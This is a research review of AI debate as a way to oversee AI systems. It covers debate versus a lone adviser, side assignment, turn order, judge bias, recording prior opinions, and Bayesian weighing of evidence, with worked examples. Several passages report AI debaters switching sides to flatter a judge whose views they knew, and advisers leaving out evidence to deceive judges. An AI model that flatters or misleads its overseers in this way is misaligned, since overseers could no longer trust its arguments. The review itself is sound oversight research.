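As in the sum example, an opponent's silence is evidence too. A judge who sees only quotations can't check that a story never mentions bounty hunters, but if it did, the debater whose case that helped would surely have quoted the passage.

None of this shows that debate can make up for a difference in ability. A layperson can read the same textbook as a physicist and still be less able to judge an argument about it. The six open tasks come closer to testing such a difference, and their results were mixed. Human judges may do better than models in this situation. When Carro and colleagues tested lay readers on unfamiliar technology, with no hidden text and no verified quotations, debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it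 at about 50%. However, those readers lacked facts more than reasoning skill.

Outside an experiment, there is little reason to keep a source from a judge who could use it. On the reading tasks, every model judge that Kenton and colleagues tested did best when it read the article and ignored the debaters. Debate is for sources that are too long or difficult for the judge to use directly, and the debaters should then have to cite something that the judge or a program can check.

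### One adviser or two opponents

A lone adviser can win by leaving things out. In a study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers working alone deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in this single-adviser format, the judge had failed to extract a key piece of evidence from the adviser. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for sessions with a lone adviser, and revealed less of the story under discussion. Debaters also quoted less per round. The researchers suggest that a claim needs less proof in a debate because it gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

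The gap in accuracy between the two formats may grow as models get better at arguing. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by choosing the best of larger numbers of drafts. The judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. For anyone who expects AI systems to get better at arguing, this trend is a stronger reason to prefer debate than the gap itself.

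Consultancy is an easy comparison to beat, however, because researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, and real advisers are usually right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested advisers who argued for the answer they would have given themselves. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right equally often. This kind of consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than debate on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and debate was less accurate with weaker ones.

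An opponent helps the judge when the adviser is wrong. Judges who heard a lone adviser were about as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. With an opponent, they were somewhat less accurate when the adviser had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had not. An opponent is therefore more useful to someone deciding which answers to reward in training than to someone who wants a quick answer from a reliable system, who may reasonably do without one.

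### Assigned or chosen sides

Most experimenters assign the sides. This guarantees that the debaters disagree, and it gives the judge no clue about which answer the system favours. The drawback is that at least one copy of a model may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. Models trained to be honest tend to resist this, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues feared a subtler failure, in which both debaters drift to the same position and word it differently, so they required each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument throughout.

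A model can believe a wrong answer, so a debater who argues for the right one may not be arguing for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated truth from belief by first measuring what four models believed. They asked each model subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They discarded any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of 300.

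In some of the debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote the description to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would read about a vindictive judge. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description. Letting debaters choose their sides can therefore lead them to flatter the judge if they know the judge's views.

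The researchers also had the models argue both sides of every question. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing the writers or their beliefs, it rated arguments that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. A judge who rewards polish might therefore favour the less sincere debater.

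Carro and colleagues read the first result as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge, a single model, picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of who was arguing, so its opinions probably decided many of the verdicts. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often on the side they believed even if sincerity added nothing to their arguments. The questions also have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincere debaters lead a judge to the truth.

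If the advantage is real, it helps the judge only to the extent that the debaters' beliefs are true. When two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned the true answer argues against its own view, and having the copies switch sides doesn't change this. A different model might not share the mistake, which would make it a better opponent.

For supervision, a mixed rule seems best, in which one debater defends the answer it would give anyway and the other has to oppose it. This tests the answer the system would actually give and ensures that the judge hears an objection. Neither debater should learn the judge's opinions beforehand. Carro and colleagues took this precaution in their 2026 experiments, recording the judges' prior beliefs but not disclosing them to the debaters.

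### Speaking in turn or at the same time

When debaters speak in turn, the second speaker can answer everything the first has said, but nobody answers the second speaker's closing statement. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments on moral questions, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. The researchers also ran simultaneous debates, in which each debater sees only the earlier rounds, and they kept to that format in 2026.

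Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats. They used questions with correct answers, and perhaps speaking last matters less when a judge has facts to go on, but the judges and debaters differed too, which could also explain the result. Simultaneous turns are the safer choice because their drawbacks are small. Every reply comes a round late, and both closing statements go unanswered.

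Michael and colleagues combined the formats. Their debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge saw neither speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

Model judges also tend to favour whichever answer appears in a certain position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. Kenton and colleagues found that placing the answers at random was enough to get a fair average. Random placement works for measuring accuracy over hundreds of questions, but a single dispute is still worth judging twice, because if the verdict changes with the order, the arguments didn't decide it.

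In multi-agent discussion, where the participants look for a joint answer, the first speaker has the advantage instead. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one speak in a fixed order for four rounds. The stronger model had less influence when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the group's final answers were less accurate. Telling it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence. The effect probably differs from that in judged debate because a colleague may build on an earlier speech that an opponent would attack. A chair who wants an expert's view to count should let the expert speak first, or collect everyone's answers before the discussion.

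### Rounds, questions and length

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who assigned 80% to the right answer would need to reach about 83% after another round to offset the penalty. The penalty was meant to keep judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

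Judges often stopped too soon. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, they had decided after a single round, before either side could refute the other. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and stopped at once, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

Extra rounds rarely help. Khan and colleagues tried up to six and found that model judges did best after one or two, while the accuracy of a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell after the second. They used three so that debaters could criticise in the second round and defend themselves in the third. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Extra rounds may still help some weak judges. *Debate Training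 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra reply helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions made no difference to the accuracy of human judges and lowered that of model judges. This is surprising, because the judge knows what is still unclear. But the debates were about stories hidden from the judge, and the debaters may already have known which passages mattered.

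Word limits exist partly because length itself persuades. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often with a model judge. The researchers then asked for 100 words and rejected any argument under 70 or over 150. They allowed a lone adviser twice as many words as each debater, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Carro and colleagues also chose 100 words a turn, but did so to hold the attention of human judges.

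### Opponents or joint inquiry

All these rules assume that the debaters should oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had them work together instead. Two models answer a question separately and give their reasons. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise, step or sub-question that the disagreement depends on. Each then reconsiders its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

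The questions came from three collections of expert-level problems, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept 620 questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. They reached 62.1% after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after standard debate, in which neither model could change its answer.

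One of the two models was always right, so a judge who guessed would have scored 50%. The debates therefore did not help these judges choose. Judges did better, scoring 57.0%, when they read an argument from each model and the models did not respond to each other. Arguing back and forth seems to have made the right answer harder for a weak judge to recognise.

The advantage of joint inquiry also depended heavily on the models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, compared with 46.3% for debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, joint inquiry scored 56.5% and debate 52.2%, but separate arguments beat both at 59.3%. GPT-4o gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 36.1% of its decisions about whether to switch.

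The judge may also have had little to decide. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each collection, and in the cases the researchers checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer more than 99% of the time. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models settled on the correct answer. Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a supervisor would have to know which model was better. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than joint inquiry.

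The best argument for joint inquiry is that it lets a model admit a mistake. A debater who notices halfway through that the opponent is right has to go on defending the wrong answer, and a weak judge may believe it. Two honest models that look for the point their disagreement depends on can instead settle the dispute themselves or leave the judge one small question.

But the method relies on their honesty, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. That seems too pessimistic about debate, since verdicts in the hidden-story experiments were right 84% of the time even though human debaters were trying to deceive the judge. An opponent who gains from exposing a lie has more reason to look for one than a partner whose task is to reach agreement. If two partners agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap,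 the judge also loses the warning that a disagreement would have given.

Joint inquiry is therefore the better choice when the judge is weak and the models are trustworthy but make different mistakes. If one model may be trying to mislead, the judge needs the other to argue against it. A supervisor can combine the two approaches by having the models look for the crux together and then argue about it as opponents, while the judge can still see their original answers. Jiang and colleagues did not test that combination.

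The table gives a reasonable starting point for a debate whose purpose is to find the right answer.

| Setting | Reason | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two opponents instead of one adviser | A lone adviser can leave out unfavourable evidence | The second debater concedes, or defends the same position in other words |
| One debater defends its own answer and the other must oppose it | The debate tests the answer the system would really give | The first debater's answer changes when it learns who is judging |
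| Simultaneous turns, with a second reading in the opposite order | Neither side gets the only unanswered closing statement | The verdict changes when the order does |
| Two or three rounds, plus one after any change of mind | Each side can answer the other before the judge decides | The judge stops after the opening statements, or grows less accurate as the rounds go on |
| Short, equal word limits | Longer arguments win more often regardless of quality | Debaters leave serious objections unanswered for lack of space |
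| The judge reads the source, or verified quotations if it is too long | A debater can invent facts that nobody can check | Debaters recycle old quotations or assert things without citing anything |
| Joint inquiry only between models the supervisor trusts | Honest models can correct themselves and narrow the dispute | A model gives up its answer without naming a flaw in it, and the judge accepts the agreement unchecked |

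## Recording an opinion before hearing the arguments

The judge should write down an answer and a level of confidence before reading any arguments, because the final verdict alone doesn't show how much the debate helped. In experiments on science and technology by Carro and colleagues, lay readers were right 41% of the time before the debates and about 58% afterward. The language model GPT-4o was right 86% of the time before and about 85% afterward, so it gained nothing measurable, having already known most of the answers. Without the earlier answers, the debates would seem to have helped the model more than the readers.

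Recording a first answer also helps to expose bias. If a judge ends almost every debate on the side they started on, the arguments may have had little effect on their verdicts. The record also preserves the judge's earlier view, which is hard to reconstruct once they have heard persuasive speeches or learned what experts think. *Six Roles for Inclination* considers people who accept that the experts are probably right, although their own original reasoning still seems sound to them. It argues that this remaining inclination toward their own view has several uses, including making inquiring groups more accurate.

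The first answer is an early version of the judge's independent impression. The judge updates it by writing a second answer right after the debate, before hearing anyone else's opinion.

### Lay readers and unfamiliar technology

Each participant in Carro and colleagues' single-judge experiments judged one debate or one consultancy. They first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed to do so reliably. About half chose the true statement. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave it up as unviable. They made this second choice, and rated their confidence in it, both before and after the arguments.

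Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers had the first answers, they could also count who changed their mind and in which direction.

| Format | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
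|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 | 53 | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 39 | 18 | 16 |

Debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. A lone adviser changed more minds, correcting 41% of those who started out wrong and misleading 44% of those who started out right. Accuracy was around 50% both before and after people heard the adviser, so without their recorded first answers, the adviser would seem to have hardly affected anyone.

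The comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain than these figures suggest. Carro and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference for human judges, and groups of this size could easily differ by nine points in final accuracy by chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The best evidence for debate here is that it rarely misled people who were already right.

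Confidence rose significantly in both formats, from 58 to 68 with debate and from 57 to 73 with consultancy, but the larger rise with consultancy came with no gain in accuracy. After a debate, though, confident answers were more often right. In a larger pool that included people who would later deliberate in groups, 61% of all post-debate answers were right, compared with 74% of those with confidence of at least 75. A supervisor could accept only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard many others. At a threshold of 85, only 28% of the answers remained, and 75% of them were right.

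People who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than the others, but this difference wasn't significant. The separate gains of the two belief groups weren't significant either. Readers with the false general belief went from 20% to 44%, still worse than chance, and readers with the true one went from 62% to 70%.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. After the debate about supersonic flight policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this figure is close to the 57.6% for the question debated. However, the margin of error on the difference runs from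 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit carries over.

### AI judges and assigned beliefs

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Among models with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, just short of significance, and fell significantly with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Three small open models became less accurate, but the fall was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which went from 72.3% to 47.5%.

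The order of the arguments explains much of Gemma's fall. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. When such a judge changes its opinion a lot, the change may reflect only which argument came first.

Other AI judges had an assigned belief, either true or false. On average across both kinds of belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%), but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.

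Judges with a false belief are the harder test. Their accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. These three changes were significant before correction for multiple tests. Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 13.1% to 8.1% was not significant. In the version with a different final question, Claude moved further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false one. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its average accuracy doesn't show the effect of the debates.

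These results are weak evidence about how a model treats its own mistakes. The judges had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a falsehood may have given more weight to the first instruction.

### Judges with strong views

Few of Carro and colleagues' readers had much reason to care about supercomputers, but many people had firm opinions about COVID-19, the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to know whether debate could overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to undervalue the rest. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks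 block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

GPT-4o played the debaters and, in consultancy, the lone adviser. Across 448 sessions of each format, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point gap in final accuracy was significant.

The gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy was a significant 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but they responded differently to the lone adviser in consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%.

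Rahman and colleagues' figures point more towards judges deferring to an adviser who disagreed with them than resisting, although the paper suggests that judges often resisted. When the adviser opposed the judge's first answer, the judge switched to the adviser's side in about 60% of sessions. Judges who were wrong gave way to a correct adviser 75% of the time, and judges who were right gave way to a mistaken one 51% of the time (61% among mainstream judges).

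Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result. Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard a lone adviser. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The experiment is less informative about confirmation bias than its design suggests. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%, so their general views made little difference to their answers on these claims. Among Carro and colleagues' readers, the equivalent figures were 62% and 20%. Rahman and colleagues therefore show that debate can help people with strong views, but not that it corrects the mistakes those views cause.

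Debate corrected judges' wrong first answers less often when the judges were more confident in them. It corrected 62% of those given with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. The researchers compared debate with consultancy at each confidence level but did not compare the levels with one another, so the trend is only suggestive.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their participants. These AI judges reached 78.5% after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile. The human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%. Carro and colleagues found that their judges with assigned beliefs did no better than people, and they suggest that the studies may differ in how far the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

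### Deferring to the system being judged

In both experiments, judges gave their first answers before any AI system had argued for one. A supervisor checking an AI system, however, often knows or can guess its answer from the start. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting errors into following bad advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

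Recchia and colleagues suspected that deference had helped to produce an encouraging early result in scalable oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an imperfect language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for MMLU, a collection of factual exam questions, they found that participants did best when they asked the model nothing, and that they sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong.

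Longer conversations may be a sign of harder questions. But the pattern also fits a simple rule of relying on yourself when you know the answer and otherwise accepting whatever the model says. The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, where the rule would have been of little use because they rarely knew the answer themselves.

Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The judge knows the answers to 40 and has to guess on the other 60. The model gets three-quarters of each group right. A later, stronger model gets all of the 40 right and misses only six of the 60.

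| Who answers | Right on the 40 questions the judge knows | Right on the other 60 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model alone | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Judge using the rule | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Stronger model alone | 40 | 54 | 94 |
| Judge using the rule with the stronger model | 40 | 54 | 94 |

With the first model, the rule gives 85 right answers, ten more than the model alone. The judge corrects only the ten mistakes on questions they could have answered without help, and misses all 15 on the other questions, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant to catch. With the stronger model, the total rises to 94, but the judge adds nothing and still can't find any of the six remaining errors.

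For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer from memory. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants set a slider to show how probable they thought each of two possible answers was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and set the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they set it a final time. Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.

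GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with its suggestions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The overall rise was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants could partly tell them apart.

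The participants' written explanations suggest why research didn't help more. One accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have uncovered a mistake. A layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes may find many pages that support the uncontroversial parts of an answer but none that address the part that is wrong. A well-informed opponent's failure to dispute an answer in a debate is stronger evidence.

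Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign anyone to do the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The questions that misled GPT-4 may also have been ones on which ordinary web pages mislead people. The researchers did recruit ten other people to work without AI help, and this group was right 73% of the time. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did worse than almost everyone. The group is too small to show that seeing the model's answer does harm, but its results give no sign that seeing the answer helped.

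An earlier experiment, described in the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, tested a simple remedy. The 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5, which on its own was right 75% of the time. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model alone. Those who first read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read the arguments did better than the others on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with AI judges, who benefited most from hearing an opponent when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer.

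### What to write down, and how to read it

Recchia and colleagues' three slider settings are a good basis for a practical procedure because they separate the effect of learning the system's answer from the effect of examining it.

1. Before learning which answer the system prefers, write down an answer, the probability that it is right and a one-line reason. A judge with no idea should write 50%.
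2. If the system's answer has to be disclosed, write down a new probability immediately afterwards, before reading any arguments.
3. During the debate, note any point that changes the probability substantially.
4. Straight after the debate, write down the final answer, its probability and the argument that mattered most. Give a reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing.
5. Only then look at other people's opinions, and record any further change separately.

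The requirement to justify agreement comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also recommends auditing a sample of agreements to catch people who approve everything.

Judges who record an opinion may cling to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), language models that received advice changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they couldn't. An AI judge should therefore give its first answer in a separate session, and somebody else should keep the record. Putting a human judge's first answer out of sight makes sense too, although this experiment tested only models. Carro and colleagues can't show whether recording an answer affects people's verdicts, because all their participants recorded one.

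Suppose a judge thinks there is a 55% chance that Frontier was an exascale computer. The judge drops to 35% after learning that the AI system being examined answered "petascale", then rises to 80% after the debate. The first change is deference, since the judge has learned only the system's answer. The second change, a rise of 45 points, is the effect of the debate. If the judge recorded only the first and last figures, the record would show a rise of 25 points and would not show the drop from deference.

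A large change of opinion during a debate is a good sign if the judge can name the claim that caused it and the claim holds up when checked. If the judge can say only that one debater sounded surer, the change deserves no more trust than one produced by a lone adviser. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 19 of the 23 readers who changed their answer ended up right, compared with only 16 of 34 after consultancy, where readers heard from a lone adviser.

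An opinion that stays the same after a debate is harder to interpret than one that changes. A judge who stays at 50% has learned nothing usable, and another method is needed to answer the question. A judge who stays at 95% may have known the answer all along or may have ignored the debate. One way to find out is to ask the judge for the best argument on the other side and what is wrong with it. The judge's record on similar questions matters too. Among Carro and colleagues' readers, who had mostly started out wrong, 49% of those who kept their answer after a debate were right. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, whose initial answers were right 64% of the time, about 73% of those who kept their answer were right.

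Before relying on a judge, a supervisor can have them judge debates about questions with known answers, then compare the share of the judge's wrong first answers that the debates corrected with the share of right ones they overturned. If the two rates are about equal, as they were with Carro and colleagues' lone adviser, the judge is changing their mind without getting closer to the truth.

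## Weighing the arguments

After forming a first opinion, the judge has to decide how much each argument should change it. Most people do this intuitively. A more explicit method is to treat every claim as evidence and estimate how much better one answer explains it than the other does.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Evidence that would turn up 60% of the time under one answer and 10% of the time under the other has a likelihood ratio of 6. To use it, the judge states their prior, the opinion they held before seeing the evidence, as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio. A judge who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 6 to 1, or about 86%. This rule is a form of Bayes' theorem.

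The full procedure has six steps.

1. List the claims in plain words, dropping the debaters' phrasing.
2. Find the claims on which the answer turns. If a claim is equally probable under both answers, cross it out, however impressive it sounds.
3. Check what can be checked, starting with the claims that would move the answer furthest.
4. For each remaining claim, estimate how probable the evidence is under each answer, and divide one figure by the other.
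5. Allow for claims that depend on one another. When estimating each probability, take the evidence already counted as given.
6. Multiply the prior odds by all the ratios and turn the result back into a probability. Then change the least certain figure and see whether the verdict survives.

### A damp ceiling

Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom ceiling. A roofer blames the roof, a plumber blames a pipe in the loft, and each wants the repair job. The homeowner is the judge. Before hearing either of them, she wrote down that pipes are the more common cause and put the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of a pipe.

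The roofer says the patch appeared the day after a storm, two tiles above it have slipped, and daylight shows through the roof at that spot. The plumber says the water meter keeps turning when every tap is off. He adds that the roofer overcharges. That may be true, but it is no more likely to be true if the pipe is leaking than if the roof is, so she crosses it out.

She then checks the rest. She has a dated photograph of the patch, she can see the slipped tiles from the garden and the daylight from the loft, and she watches the meter for an hour with the taps off. All four claims are true. Her estimates look like this:

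| Evidence | Probability if the roof leaks | Probability if a pipe leaks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch appeared the day after a storm | 60% | 10% | 6 for the roof |
| Two tiles have slipped | 80% | 40% | 2 for the roof |
| Daylight shows, given that the tiles have slipped | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The meter turns with the taps off | 10% | 80% | 8 for the pipe |

Taken alone, the daylight would be twice as likely if the roof leaked as if it didn't. But it comes through the gap left by the slipped tiles, so once she has taken the tiles into account, the daylight is no further evidence of a leak.

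Her prior odds for the roof are 1 to 2. Multiplying ½ × 6 × 2 × 1 × ⅛ gives ¾, so the odds are 4 to 3 for the pipe, a probability of 57%. If she had counted the daylight as a separate point worth 2, she would have ended at 60% for the roof and hired the roofer.

A figure of 57% from such rough estimates isn't much to act on. If the ratio for the storm were above 8 instead of 6, the roof would become the more likely cause. The calculation is still useful because it shows that she needs another test, such as turning off the water for two days to see whether the patch dries.

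The plumber's claim has a ratio of 8 only because she looked at the meter. If she had taken his word, her only evidence would be that he says the meter turns, which he might say anyway to get the job. Suppose he would say it 30% of the time when the meter was still. He would then make the claim 86% of the time if a pipe leaks and 37% of the time if the roof does, a ratio of only 2.3, and the roof would be the more likely source, at 72%. If the plumber knew the roofer might check the meter, he might lie only 5% of the time, and the ratio would rise to 5.6. An opponent who might check a claim makes it stronger evidence, though still weaker than if she checks it herself.

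Courts have argued about whether judges should use Bayesian reasoning. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a statistician and a judge, defend it as an aid to finding facts, with a role that is "therapeutic" but not defining. That seems about right for the homeowner too. Nobody can measure most of the probabilities in her table, but writing them down kept her from counting the same hole in the roof twice.

### The Rootclaim debate

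Judges seldom publish figures like these, but both judges of a $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19 did. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, offered the bet. His project Rootclaim applies Bayesian calculations to public controversies and had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals.

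Alexander (2024) described the debate at length in *Practically-A-Book Review*. He also held the stakes, for a fee of $1,000. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, most of it spent checking claims and writing a decision. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each, the sides gave long presentations, then took questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the session on genes.

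The judges ruled separately, and both decided for Miller, though either could have declared a draw. The case shows how two careful judges weighed a large body of evidence, but not whether they were right, because the origin of the virus remains disputed.

Neither Stansifer nor Van Treuren relied mainly on a calculation. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about what had persuaded him before adding a Bayesian estimate. He wasn't convinced that the method suited the question, but he had criticised Rootclaim's calculation at length and thought it only fair to attempt his own. Van Treuren, who wrote 10,000 words, tried intuitive reasoning and the calculation separately and was relieved when they agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because intuitions still go into the choice of evidence and numbers, where they are harder to see.

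Explicit figures do help readers find what the verdicts depended on. In Alexander's table, Stansifer's estimates come to about 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin and van Treuren's to 285 to 1, while Wilf's come to 533 to 1 for a laboratory leak. Much of the gap comes from how they weighed the fact that the first known cases were at the Huanan Seafood Market, where traders sold live wild animals. Stansifer counted this as 2,000 to 1 for an animal origin, van Treuren as 1,000 to 1 and Wilf as only 2 to 1. Putting Wilf's figure into the judges' calculations would cut Stansifer's total to 1.3 to 1 for an animal origin and turn van Treuren's into 1.8 to 1 for a laboratory leak. Wilf (2024) made the same point in *COVID origins debate*, arguing that the case for an animal origin collapses without the market evidence.

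### Where the market figure came from

Miller reasoned that a laboratory leak could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that about one resident in 10,000 was a vendor at the market. That gives the probability of the evidence if the virus leaked. Wilf pointed out that a likelihood ratio also needs the probability of the same evidence if the virus came from animals. An animal virus could have reached people at a farm, a restaurant or another market, and he put the chance of this market at under 3%. That estimate lowers the ratio favoring an animal origin from 10,000:1 to at most 300:1.

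Wilf also thought that 1 in 10,000 was far too low. During periods when China had almost no COVID, several new outbreaks appeared first in seafood markets, including a large one in Beijing. He concluded that such markets attract early clusters wherever the virus comes from. Miller replied that infected goods had arrived at those markets from abroad. In a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander agreed and added that this explanation couldn't apply to Wuhan in 2019, because there was no earlier outbreak to import the virus from.

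Alexander's estimate shows how a judge can use an objection without fully accepting it. He started at 10,000 to 1 and divided by four because he thought the market accounted for about a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to spread in Wuhan. He then divided by five because Wilf, who had studied the question closely, disagreed so strongly, which left 500 to 1. He acknowledged that the division by five was a guess, but readers can see how much it changed his estimate.

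The ratio also depends on how precisely the judge describes the evidence. *Bayesian reasoning on maps* gives the example of the location of the first cases. Described as "in Wuhan", the location favours a leak, since few cities have a laboratory that does this research, and Rootclaim counted it as 54 to 1. Described as "at a market across town from the laboratory", it favours animals. A judge should count both by multiplying the ratio for the city by the ratio for the market within the city. With Rootclaim's 54 to 1 for a leak and van Treuren's 1,000 to 1 for animals, the location as a whole would favour animals by about 19 to 1. The post therefore goes too far when it concludes that the apparent link with the laboratory disappears at the finer scale.

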